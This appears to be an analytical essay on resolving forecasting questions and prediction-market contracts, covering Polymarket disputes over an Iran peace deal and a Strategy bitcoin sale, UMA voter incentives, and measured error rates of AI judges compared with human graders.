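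Many annulments happen because the author assumed something that turned out to be false. One question asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature to explain its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had introduced one before the question opened, and the author didn't know. Other questions are annulled because the data needed to resolve them isn't available. Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 questions that language models had written, and the expert annulled three. A government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one of them, and the sources named in the other two did not publish the required data. AI judges annulled a much smaller share, 5 of the full set of 1,499.

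Annulment can also distort forecasts. Some questions can realistically end only in "yes" or annulment, because no evidence would establish a "no". Suppose the event has a 30% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 30% gets a poor score if it happens and no score if it doesn't, so forecasters do best by saying 100%, whatever they believe. Metaculus therefore warns against such questions.

Annulling questions may also make forecasters as a group look more accurate than they are. Resolution criteria are most likely to fail when something unexpected happens, so annulment removes some of the surprising outcomes that forecasters would have predicted worst.

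### The Iran peace deal

A betting market can't drop a question so easily, because it holds the bettors' money. On Polymarket, people trade shares in the possible answers to a question. Each share pays $1 if its answer wins and nothing if it loses.

Anyone can propose an answer to a Polymarket question by putting up a bond, typically $750, according to *Resolution*, a page of the site's documentation. If nobody disputes the proposal within two hours, it stands. Anyone who disputes it must put up an equal bond, and a new round of proposals begins. If someone disputes the second proposal too, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the answer. They can also split the payout at 50 cents a share, though this is rare.

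Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found disputes in 558 of Polymarket's 140,582 events, or 0.4%. Independent graders could disagree more often than that, because anyone who disputes a proposed answer risks losing a bond. A trader with $50 at stake therefore has little reason to challenge an answer that looks wrong.

By June 15, 2026, traders had exchanged more than $345 million over whether and when the US and Iran would sign a peace deal, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). The contracts had different deadlines, including June 15 itself. To qualify as a "permanent peace deal", an agreement had to include an explicit statement that the fighting between the US and Iran was over or would stop for good, or give some other clear sign of a "lasting end to hostilities", according to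 the contract wording quoted in The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). Explicitly temporary agreements did not count.

In mid-June the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding, and both sides of the bet found support in it. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* quotes a declaration of "the immediate and permanent end of military operations", followed by a commitment to "reach a final agreement within 60 days". Holders of "No" shares argued that the deal was only interim because a final agreement was still to come.

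The 60 days weaken the case for "Yes" less than they first seem to, because in the passage Ynetnews quotes they limit the negotiations, not the end of the fighting. Two countries can stop a war for good while they still disagree about sanctions. However, critics said the deal included a 60-day ceasefire, and on June 17 President Trump said that if he didn't like the memorandum, "we'll go back to shooting at them". Neither his remark nor the attacks between the two countries that Ynetnews later reported prove that "No" was right, because the rule was about what the agreement indicated, not whether the peace would last.

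The date was also in doubt. According to Ynetnews, the June 15 contract required an official signing, or public announcements by both governments that they had signed. Trump had written on June 14 that the deal was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council had confirmed that the two countries had finalised a memorandum. But the official signing took place on June 17. A careful grader could have accepted that the deal was permanent and still answered "No" for June 15.

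The token holders voted "Yes", and Polymarket resolved the market that way. The vote does not show what they thought of each of the two objections. Some may have considered a finalised text equivalent to a signed one, and others may not have considered the date.

### Strategy's bitcoin sale

The other dispute involved plainer words than "permanent". Strategy, a company that owns more than 800,000 bitcoins, had not disclosed selling any since 2022. A Polymarket contract would resolve "Yes" if Strategy "sells any of its Bitcoin" by the end of May 31, 2026. Its main source was "information from MSTR and onchain data". MSTR is Strategy's stock symbol, and onchain data are the public records of bitcoin transactions.

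On June 1, Strategy disclosed in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31. Galaxy (2026), an investment firm that held "Yes" shares, describes what happened next. The market's estimate of the chance of "Yes" jumped from 10% to about 80%. Polymarket then posted "additional context" that included the sentence "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price of a "Yes" share fell below one cent within seconds. Traders disputed two proposals to resolve the market as "No", and the token holders' vote ended in "No" on June 3.

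Strategy sold bitcoin before the deadline, which nobody seriously disputed, so a clairvoyant could easily have answered the original question. The only problem was that the criteria didn't specify when evidence of the sale had to appear.

The best argument for a cut-off is that without one, a market could never safely resolve "No", because evidence of a sale might emerge years later. But the cut-off for evidence can be later than the deadline for the event, for example by a week, to give filings time to appear. Metaculus has a default rule that would have covered this case. For questions about when something will happen, it uses the date the event met the criteria, even if conclusive evidence arrives later.

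Galaxy calls Polymarket's statement a retroactive rule change. Galaxy had a financial interest in saying so, but the original wording supports its reading. Polymarket's documentation allows clarifications in rare cases, but they "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question". Whether this clarification changed the intent depends on whether the question was meant to ask about a sale or only a publicly confirmed one.

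Two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket, its chief executive and others in a New York state court on July 3. According to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), they allege breach of contract, deceptive practices and false advertising. They claim Polymarket added a requirement of public confirmation after the fact, and they seek damages that include the $1 each of their "Yes" shares would have paid. Polymarket had not publicly responded to the suit when The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* appeared.

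It is hard to predict which rules will cause trouble, even if both problems look easy to prevent in hindsight. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 549 disputed events and 549 undisputed ones. The best model classified 57% of them correctly and the worst 40%, where guessing would get 50%. They conclude that disputes arise mainly from events in the world, such as conflicting reports, rather than from unclear wording. Better readers might still be able to spot the weak rules, but a loose rule causes no dispute until a borderline case occurs. If the US and Iran had signed a full peace treaty, or had kept fighting, nobody would have needed to argue about "permanent".

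### Token holders as graders

Hundreds of people took part in the Iran vote, and The Block reported while it was still open that more than 99% of the voting power was behind "Yes". That much agreement would be strong evidence if the voters had judged the question independently, like separate graders on a large panel.

UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* argues that voters will settle on the true answer. Votes are secret until everyone has voted, so nobody can copy another voter. The system relies on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who must pick the same answer without communicating will converge on whichever one stands out. If the question is who won a football match, the true answer stands out.

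In a borderline case, an earlier ruling or a statement from Polymarket, for example, may stand out instead. Galaxy reports that UMA voters treat Polymarket's clarifications as binding and have never overturned one. Voters also discuss disputes at length in public chat channels before they vote. Secret ballots stop them from copying one another's votes, but voters who rely on the same arguments can still make the same mistakes.

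The rewards also encourage voters to predict the majority. UMA defines the correct vote as the one the majority chose, and takes 0.1% of a voter's staked tokens for each incorrect vote. Suppose a voter believes the right answer is "No" but sees a 70% chance that the majority will say "Yes". The expected penalty is 0.07% of the stake for voting "No" and 0.03% for voting "Yes", so the voter can expect to lose less by voting against their own judgment. With $100,000 of tokens staked, the difference is only $40, which is small enough for an honest voter to ignore. But voters who side with the majority also share the penalties that others pay, which slightly strengthens the incentive to vote with the expected majority.

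A voter's bet on the outcome can matter much more. A voter with 100,000 "Yes" shares receives $100,000 if "Yes" wins and nothing if it loses. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis of how common such conflicts are. At least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in about one in five disputes at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the result. These figures don't show how often conflicts of interest decided a dispute, because one voter among hundreds may not change the result. A voter with more voting power could have more influence, and in most disputes the ten largest wallets held over half of the voting power.

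A prominent voter known as "Scout", who admitted to voting on markets while betting on them, told the Journal that the alternative to conflicted traders was "morons with no conflict of interest". Having money at stake does give people a reason to read the rules closely, but it also gives them a reason to prefer one reading, which Lehner and colleagues' blinded graders did not have.

UMA weights votes by tokens, which further reduces the value of a large panel. One bettor who lost about $2,300 on the Iran market analysed the vote and gave the results to Ynetnews. Of 565 voters, the largest had 16.7% of the voting power, the five largest 41.7%, and the seven largest, who all voted "Yes", 50.3%. The bettor concluded that seven people had effectively decided the outcome.

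That conclusion is too strong. If "Yes" finished with 99% of the voting power, it also received about 98% of the voting power held by the 558 voters outside the seven largest, so it would have won without those seven. But the smaller voters' votes would be weak evidence if they voted "Yes" because they expected the large holders to do so.

The concentration of votes has a cost even if everyone votes independently. When votes have unequal weights, the effective number of voters is:

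effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares of the vote)

With the shares the bettor reported, this is at most about 21, no matter how the remaining votes were divided. Any correlation between the voters' errors would lower it further.

### The cost of precision

Precise criteria can lead graders to agree on an answer that is wrong about what happened. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* describes a market on whether the Department of Government Efficiency, a US cost-cutting body connected with Elon Musk, would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts before March. The criteria relied on the total shown on a particular website. The site showed more than $3 billion, but Protos says the figure was based on false claims by the department. Any two graders who checked the site would have agreed, but both could have been wrong about the cuts.

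If a precise question has the same answer as the question people care about 85% of the time, it gives them the wrong answer 15% of the time, even if its graders never make a mistake. That is higher than the 12% error rate estimated for a single grader of Lehner and colleagues' vague events. The precise question may still make a contest fairer, even if the results are less useful.

Asking several precise questions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the US loses first place in GDP but the dollar remains the world's main reserve currency. To judge whether the US has declined as a world power, people still have to decide how much each result matters, and they may disagree about that as much as they did about the original question.

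Precision also takes effort. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* thinks that many questions on Manifold, another prediction market, are far too vague, but that many people would not ask questions at all if they had to be as precise as Metaculus requires. Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, which favours events that appear in published statistics over those that someone would have to investigate.

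People who wrote intelligence forecasts made a stronger case for vagueness to Lehner and colleagues. They argued that requirements for clarity severely limited their ability to say what they meant. For instance, "backing down" conveys that a government will accept something worse than the outcome it said it wanted, including concessions that no one thought of in advance. A criterion about suspending enrichment would miss a settlement in which Iran kept enriching uranium but shipped it all abroad. Many also preferred words like "likely" to numbers, which they thought suggested a precision that their judgments didn't have.

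The argument about meaning is a good one, but the authors' definition of "backing down" is very broad. In most negotiated settlements, every party accepts something worse than it asked for, so by that definition Iran and its opponents could all have backed down. The definition doesn't require Iran to give up more than the others, though a reader could take the forecast to mean that. Lehner and colleagues accept that there may be valid reasons for vague forecasts but argue that someone still has to check them. They expect that forecasters will otherwise remember "fair chance" as a high probability if the event happened and a low one if it didn't.

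One compromise is to keep the vague question and name who will interpret it. For questions it considers especially important, Metaculus sometimes appoints a Resolution Council, which can be a single person, to choose the answer that best fits the criteria. A clairvoyant could answer such a question by foreseeing the council's decision, but forecasters have to predict both what will happen and how the council will interpret the question. Polymarket's traders similarly have to predict how token holders will vote.

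## How an AI judge resolves forecasts, and how often it errs

An AI judge with web search can do much the same job as a Metaculus moderator. It reads the resolution criteria, looks for evidence and gives a verdict. In a test on clearly worded questions, a group of such judges was wrong about 4% of the time. Error rates on betting contracts are often higher. Error rates on vague predictions are hard to measure because there is often no agreed answer to compare the verdicts with.

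### A resolver for clearly worded questions

Bosse and colleagues built a system that writes forecasting questions and resolves them a few months later. Language models drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other AI agents then rated each question, and the system kept only those rated "great" for both quality and clarity and "very certainly yes" for whether they could be resolved automatically. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions were left, or about 11%. One question was whether Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket would lift off on a second orbital mission between October 15 and December 31, 2025.

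The filter let some flawed questions through. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the 1,499 questions and rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise unlikely to resolve. Still, hardly any question as vague as one about "backing down" could have passed the filter.

In January 2026, after the deadlines had passed, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro each resolved every question separately. Two had identical prompts and the third had a different one. When they disagreed, a fourth agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, broke the tie.

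The prompt tells the agents to be "extremely literal" about the resolution criteria and to look for the source that the criteria name, rather than stop at a search snippet. Each agent has to write an argument that would convince someone who had just lost money on the question. It also has to imagine that it made one subtle mistake and say where it might be. Finally, it has to list the links and search queries it used. A person checking the verdict can repeat those searches, but the list won't show a source that the agent never looked for.

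The system resolved 436 questions as "yes" and 1,058 as "no", and annulled 5. A judge that always answered "no" would therefore have matched the system on 71% of the questions.

### The check against a human grader

An expert forecaster then resolved a random sample of 100 questions, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and disagreed with the system on four. The system had wrongly said "yes" once and "no" once, and it had given verdicts on two questions that the expert annulled. The expert annulled three questions in all, and the system annulled one of them.

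From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The estimate is higher than the sample's 4% because their method in effect adds one error and one correct verdict. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled. Only one expert checked the verdicts, so we don't know how often a second would have disagreed. The expert also seems to have had help from AI, though with careful verification. If that help led the expert to repeat some of the judges' mistakes, the true error rate is higher.

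The judges were weakest at recognising questions they should have annulled. The three Gemini agents on their own would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. All five annulments came from Opus, on questions where the Gemini agents disagreed. If the expert's rate of 3% holds for the whole set, about 45 questions needed annulling. The lower end of the 95% interval for that rate, 1.1%, would still mean 16.

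Bosse and colleagues blame Gemini, which tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. The prompt may also be at fault. In the printed version, the instruction is to resolve the question "YES or NO", and annulment comes up only later, in the instructions for writing the argument and listing its weaknesses. But Opus annulled five questions, so if it was given the same prompt, the wording can't be the whole explanation.

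Another common difficulty was showing that something did not happen. If the US had attacked Greenland, the news would have reported it widely, so a lack of reports is enough for a "no". A lack of reports is much weaker evidence when the event is obscure. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations connected with Venezuela to its sanctions list under particular executive orders. Answering it properly requires searching the Treasury's database. The Gemini agents found no search results suggesting it had happened, and got the question wrong.

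AI agents of the time also had trouble with websites that require filling in a form or clicking to load data, and with finding specific values in long PDF files. Some models did better than others. When a question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain road safety grants on its website within a set period, Gemini checked the current page, found a "last updated" date within the period and gave a verdict. Depending on the prompt, Opus either determined that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from the right dates.

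### What the agents' votes imply

The three Gemini agents were unanimous on 1,368 questions and split on the other 131 (8.7%). These vote counts are enough, even without a human check, to estimate how often the majority was wrong, though Bosse and colleagues do not make this estimate.

Suppose that each agent is wrong with the same probability e, that the agents err independently, and that every verdict is "yes" or "no". Then:

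probability of a split = 3e(1 − e)

probability that the majority is wrong = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

A split rate of 8.7% gives an e of 3.0%, so the majority would be wrong 0.27% of the time. That would be about four errors in all 1,499 questions, but the expert found four errors in 100 questions.

Counting disagreements between pairs of agents gives a similar estimate. The two agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, and the third disagreed with each of them on 100 to 102. Using the formula with which Lehner and colleagues converted agreement into accuracy, we can estimate that a majority would be wrong 0.2% of the time based on the pair that disagreed least, or 0.4% based on the pair that disagreed most.

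The comparison with the human check is rough. Two of the four errors were missed annulments, which the calculation leaves out because it covers only "yes" and "no" verdicts. If the true error rate were 0.27%, about 3% of samples of 100 would contain two or more errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation for the other two.

The expert also checked the system's final verdicts, not the Gemini majority's. When the agents split but had a majority, Opus disagreed with that majority 26% of the time. Bosse and colleagues don't say how the agents voted on the two questions the system got wrong, so Opus may have caused one or both errors.

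About ten of the 131 split questions seem to have drawn three different responses, perhaps "yes", "no" and no verdict. If every split had been two to one, there would have been 262 disagreeing pairs, two per question, but the reported counts add up to about 272.

The evidence of shared errors is much stronger for annulments. The Gemini agents would not have annulled any questions, so their majority vote would have missed all three that the expert annulled. More copies of the same agent would probably have missed them too.

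Shared errors could also favour particular forecasters. Bosse and colleagues used the verdicts to score forecasts by several models. Gemini 3 Pro, which did most of the judging, came first with a Brier score of 0.134, against 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5. If Gemini tends to answer "no" on obscure events, both when forecasting and when judging, its wrong verdicts will agree with its forecasts and improve its score.

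This probably doesn't explain Gemini's lead. Suppose Gemini gives an event a 10% chance and GPT-5 gives it 30%. If the event happens but the judges wrongly mark it "no", the mistake improves Gemini's score by 0.80 and GPT-5's by 0.40. It would take about 56 such mistakes, on 3.7% of the questions, to create the whole gap. The expert found wrong "yes" or "no" verdicts on only 2% of questions, and the errors went in both directions.

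### Betting contracts

A larger test suggests that bad luck in a small sample does not fully explain the gap between implied and measured error. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three models resolve 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US betting exchange. Kalshi's staff had already resolved the questions using sources named in advance, and their decisions served as the answer key. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model identified as GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text but GPT-4o in its tables. None was among the strongest available by 2026.

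Each model answered without seeing the others' answers. Individually, the models were right 81% to 82% of the time, and their majority answer was right 82.9% of the time. Kota calculates that the majority answer of three such models would be right about 91% of the time if their errors were independent.

That calculation starts from the models' known accuracy. An organiser without an answer key would have only the votes, and would estimate even lower error rates from them. The models split on 211 questions (17.7%), so the same formulas would put each model's error rate at 6.3% and the majority's at 1.1%.

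| | Bosse and colleagues | Kota |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,499 | 1,189 |
| Share on which the three judges split | 8.7% | 17.7% |
| Majority wrong if errors were independent (estimate) | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Final verdicts found wrong | 4% (of 100 checked) | 17.1% |

The measured error rate is about 15 times the implied rate in both studies. The first study checked only 100 questions, so the match between the two ratios is a coincidence, but chance can't explain the gap between the measured and implied rates in the second. The correlations between the Kalshi judges' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69.

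Some of this correlation came from the test's design, because all three models received the same web sources, up to ten for each question. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered "no". Another was whether the S&P 500 stock index would rise above 6,699.99 by the start of 2026. It did, but all ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the models took the lack of later reports to mean that the index had not reached that level. Ten more models with the same sources would probably have made the same mistakes.

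In other cases the cause is less clear. One contract would resolve "yes" if the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The models' sources put the planned cuts at roughly $825 billion, but all the models answered "no" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. Kota calls this a shared bias. Missing evidence could equally explain the answers, since the criteria required a law and a careful human with the same ten sources might also have hesitated.

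Verdicts were right 88% of the time when the models were unanimous but only 58% of the time when they split two to one, so disagreement was a useful sign of possible error. But unanimous verdicts were so common that they still accounted for 114 of the 203 errors. An organiser who sent only the split questions to a person would miss more than half of the errors.

Kota gets better results by also using the models' reported confidence. When all three models agreed and their average confidence was above the median, they were right 97.9% of the time. This covers 47% of the questions and leaves the rest for people to resolve.

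Accuracy fell to 76.1% in a second test, in which each model read the other two's reasoning and could change its answer. Kota attributes the drop to confident but wrong arguments that led models to abandon correct answers, but Kota's own counts don't fit that explanation. The models changed only 88 answers during the discussion, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. On questions where they agreed before the discussion, they were right only 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the first test. Most of the drop must therefore come from some other difference between the two tests.

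Accuracy also depends on the subject. With votes weighted by confidence, the three models were right on 93% of sports questions and 91% of election questions, but on only 79% of questions about politics, 66% of those about cryptocurrency and 58% of those about companies. The 58% is imprecise because there were only 50 questions about companies.

Chainlink, which supplies blockchain programs with outside data, describes a similar test on 1,660 Polymarket contracts in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*. According to Kota, a resolver built on GPT-4o got 89.3% of the contracts right overall, including 99.7% of those on sports but only 85.0% of those on cryptocurrency and 84.3% of those on politics. These figures may overstate the resolver's accuracy, because every contract had more than $100,000 of trading and heavily traded events tend to get more news coverage. Kota adds that Chainlink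 did not exclude events that the model might have memorised in training.

UMA, whose token holders vote on Polymarket's disputes, has its own AI judge, described in *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025). One program chooses between a web search and a calculation, a second finds an answer, and a third rejects answers that lack evidence or come too early. UMA reports that the judge is about 78% accurate across all markets and about 95% accurate when early and ambiguous cases are excluded. If both figures are right, the excluded cases make up at least 18% of the markets. At the time, the judge only made suggestions, which did not affect payouts.

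Kota reports that this judge also compares its answers with live Polymarket prices. This can catch large errors, but prices reflect the official resolution that traders expect. After Polymarket's clarification about Strategy's bitcoin sale, a judge that relied on the price would have answered "No", regardless of what the original criteria meant.

### Contracts that traders disputed

The best models did better on disputed contracts than Kota's results for split votes might suggest. Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 Polymarket contracts whose proposed resolutions traders had disputed and which had since been finally resolved. Each model answered every question three times, and its majority answer counted as its verdict.

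| Model | Matched the final resolution | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The first three models differ by only four contracts, too few to rank them. Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy, since GPT-4o Search Preview gave much more consistent answers than GPT-4o but matched fewer of the final resolutions.

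An answer that matches the final resolution is not necessarily correct. One contract, with over $200 million of trading, asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, but others disagreed because the pieces did not match or he wore no tie. The token holders voted "No". In a comparison like this one, a judge that answered "Yes" would be counted as wrong, even if the outfit was a borderline case with no right answer.

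Many of the 259 contracts may also have been easy to judge. Wen and colleagues included every resolved contract with at least one dispute. In the typical history they give, a trader disputed the first proposed answer and the second one stood, so under Polymarket's rules the contract never went to a vote. If the first proposal came too early, the question may have been easy once the event was over. Separate figures for the contracts that went to a vote would better measure how AI judges handle hard cases.

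The models may also have benefited from hindsight. Wen and colleagues told them to search only for information from before the final decision, but the search engine could still return pages updated afterwards.

### Forecasts in free text

Some forecasting questions ask for a name rather than a "yes" or "no". If the recorded answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the forecaster writes "the FBI", a program that checks whether the two texts are identical will mark the forecast wrong. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) therefore uses a language model to decide whether a forecast and the recorded answer mean the same thing.

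Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used the same method to train and test AI forecasters. One of their questions asked who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. The AI judge had the recorded answer, Yulia Svyrydenko, and only had to decide whether the forecaster had named the same person. They used one judge in training and another in the final tests. The two gave the same grade about 97% of the time, and manual checks found at least 95% of the grades accurate. If the two judges' errors were independent, 97% agreement would imply that each was right 98.5% of the time. The manual checks are consistent with that estimate but don't confirm it.

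Earlier filtering made the judges' task easy. A language model wrote about 745,000 candidate questions from news articles, and a second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer. Later steps kept only the best question from each article and dropped others, including those with numeric answers. About 52,000 questions (7%) remained, usually with answers of one to three words.

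Even a perfect judge will mark a correct forecast wrong if the recorded answer is wrong. For example, if the model that wrote the question took the wrong name from the article, a forecaster who names the right person gets no credit. Checks on the judge alone won't reveal this error, because the judge was correct that the forecast didn't match the recorded answer.

AI judges grade much more reliably when they have a recorded answer to compare against. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) tested them on exam questions. Recent models given a reference answer agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, but judges without one agreed with people poorly.

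### Vague predictions

Most vague predictions have no recorded answer, and someone has to find the predictions first. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (January 2025), Spicer tried to automate part of Arb Research's work on science fiction writers, using a newspaper article by Asimov. Spicer used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which are now old models.

The number of predictions the models found varied between runs. GPT-4o extracted between 6 and 17, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable, and o1 extracted between 12 and 17. In the run that Spicer reports as representative, the model found 15 predictions, which covered 10 of the 14 on Arb's list.

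Two of the four missing predictions were about a space station and a return to the Moon, and Spicer thinks the model merged them with other predictions about space. The other two were about birth rates, and the model may have left them out because Spicer asked only for predictions related to technology. Merging predictions can change a writer's score as much as splitting them can. If a writer makes ten predictions and gets only three wrong, all about space, the score is 70% if those three count separately and 88% if they count as one.

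The model then graded the predictions on Arb's scale of right, wrong, and ambiguous or a near miss. It gave the same grade as Arb on 7 of the 10 predictions that both had found. With so few predictions, the 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from about 40% to 89%. The human graders in Lehner and colleagues' study agreed on 79% of events, which is within that interval, so we can't tell from this result whether the model agreed with Arb more or less often than a second person would have.

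Seven out of ten is also probably too favourable. The model's grades were generally harsher than Arb's, and Spicer changed the prompt a few times to bring them closer. A fair test would use the final prompt on predictions that weren't used to adjust it.

Newer models would probably extract predictions more consistently and would certainly be better at finding out what happened. Spicer expects that more examples in the prompt could raise the agreement with Arb to about 90%. But the model would learn Arb's standards from those examples, and Luu disputes many of Arb's grades. A model given Luu's grades as examples might match Luu just as often, and the two models' grades would then differ much as Arb's and Luu's do.

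Telling an AI judge to be extremely literal, as Bosse and colleagues told their agents, would at least make it apply one standard throughout. This works well for criteria written to be read literally. But the judge would then grade Kurzweil's prediction about displays built into eyeglasses as true and disregard Luu's objection.

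## Whether AI judges agree with people as well as people agree with each other

Legal memos and research proposals have no answer key, so developers usually test an AI judge of such work by comparing how often it gives the same grade as a person with how often two people give the same grade. If the two figures are close, they take this as evidence that the judge can replace a human grader. Of three recent tests, AI judges agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other in one, slightly less often in another and much less often in the third.

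### Office work, medical advice and research proposals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations. Many of the tasks call for a spreadsheet, slide deck or similar document. Experts in the occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, both unlabeled, and chose one or called a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers also trained an AI judge, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. The judge agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

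These figures give half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so calling a tie always earns at least half credit. If people called a fifth of the comparisons ties, a judge that called every comparison a tie would score 60%. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and alpha less suitable because the grades are ordered. But alpha can handle ordered grades, and it would have measured how far agreement was above chance.

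The judge agreed with people less often on work by the more capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own answers. The judge is therefore a risky choice for comparing GPT-5 with a competitor. The figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, including those that required internet access, which the judge did not have. The experts could sometimes tell from the writing which model had produced it, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Two experts may sometimes have agreed only because both recognised a model and shared an opinion of it.

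Graders have a narrower task in HealthBench, another OpenAI test. They decide whether a model's response to a conversation about health meets a particular criterion. For 29,511 of these decisions, two to five physicians also gave verdicts. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building medical language models, used Google's Gemma-4-31B as the judge. Gemma scored 0.698 against the physicians' verdicts, while the physicians scored 0.672 against one another's.

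The measure is macro F1. Here it is the average of the two figures that de Vet and colleagues recommend reporting, agreement on "met" and agreement on "not met". Two graders who answer at random in the same proportions score 0.5. If two graders say "met" equally often, macro F1 converts directly to kappa:

kappa = 2 × macro F1 − 1

Kappa was about 0.34 between physicians, and about 0.40 between the judge and physicians if the judge graded "met" as often as they did. Both values are only "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale. The judge agreed with physicians more than another physician did, but it still often disagreed with them.

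The third test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), concerns AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues tested how often other people and AI models agreed with one researcher's preference between two proposals. Other researchers' scores matched that preference 77% of the time, while the best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. The test used 92 pairs that the first researcher had scored at least two points apart, with "strong" confidence in both scores, and no proposal appeared more than ten times. The human comparison used scores from the two researchers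 who had not discussed the proposals with the first one.

| Test | Graders decide | Judge with people | People with each other | Rescaled so that chance is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which piece of work is better | 65.7% | 70.8% | 0.31 and 0.42 |
| HealthBench | Whether a response meets a criterion | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.40 and 0.34 |
| TASTE | Which proposal is better | 60% | 77% | 0.20 and 0.54 |

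The last column is an estimate that assumes 50% agreement by chance in all three tests. Chance agreement was probably higher for GDPval, because even the best model won or tied only 47.6% of its comparisons and weaker models lost more often. The true GDPval values are therefore probably lower than 0.31 and 0.42. These lopsided results also help explain why both kinds of agreement were highest for the weakest models. When graders nearly always prefer the human's work, they often agree, as do two people who mark nearly every prediction false.

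After rescaling, people agreed with each other least in the one test where the AI judge beat them. They agreed most in TASTE, mainly because Baig and colleagues worked hard to raise agreement. Before any discussion or filtering, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time. A coin flip would match a researcher's preference 50% of the time, so it would nearly pass the usual test of whether a judge agrees with people as often as they agree with each other.

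The discussions did not help overall, since agreement with the researchers in the other pair was 53% before them and 49% after. Among judgments with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but chance could explain that because there were only 76 and 65 comparisons. The two-point gap in scores helped more, raising agreement from 64% to 79% for proposals that answered different questions. These are reasonable ways to get labels worth matching, but they favour pairs where the choice is easy, so researchers would agree much less than 77% of the time about proposals in general.

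The 77% is a rough estimate. Baig and colleagues often had to combine one researcher's score for one proposal with another researcher's score for the other, because nobody else had scored both. The more usual method compares the preferences of people who scored both proposals in a pair. It gives 83% agreement but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance in *TASTE*. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. Fable 5 wrote little before answering and apparently could not search the web. The models also could not discuss the proposals as the researchers did.

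Ninety-two pairs are also too few to rank the models. If 19 judges each tossed a coin for every pair, the best would typically score about 60% and the worst about 40%. The models' scores ranged from 41% to 60%. Fable 5 may still be better than chance, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, but its lead over the other models could be luck.

### What a human-level score can hide

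An AI judge that agrees with people exactly as often as people agree with each other could be as accurate as a person, or considerably more or less accurate.

Take 100 items that have right answers, and one person's labels for them, of which 80 are right. A second person who is equally accurate and errs independently will match 68 of the labels (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Three AI judges also match 68:

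| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 items with right labels | 68 | 64 | 48 |
| Right on the 20 items with wrong labels | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| Labels matched | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Items right | 88 | 80 | 48 |

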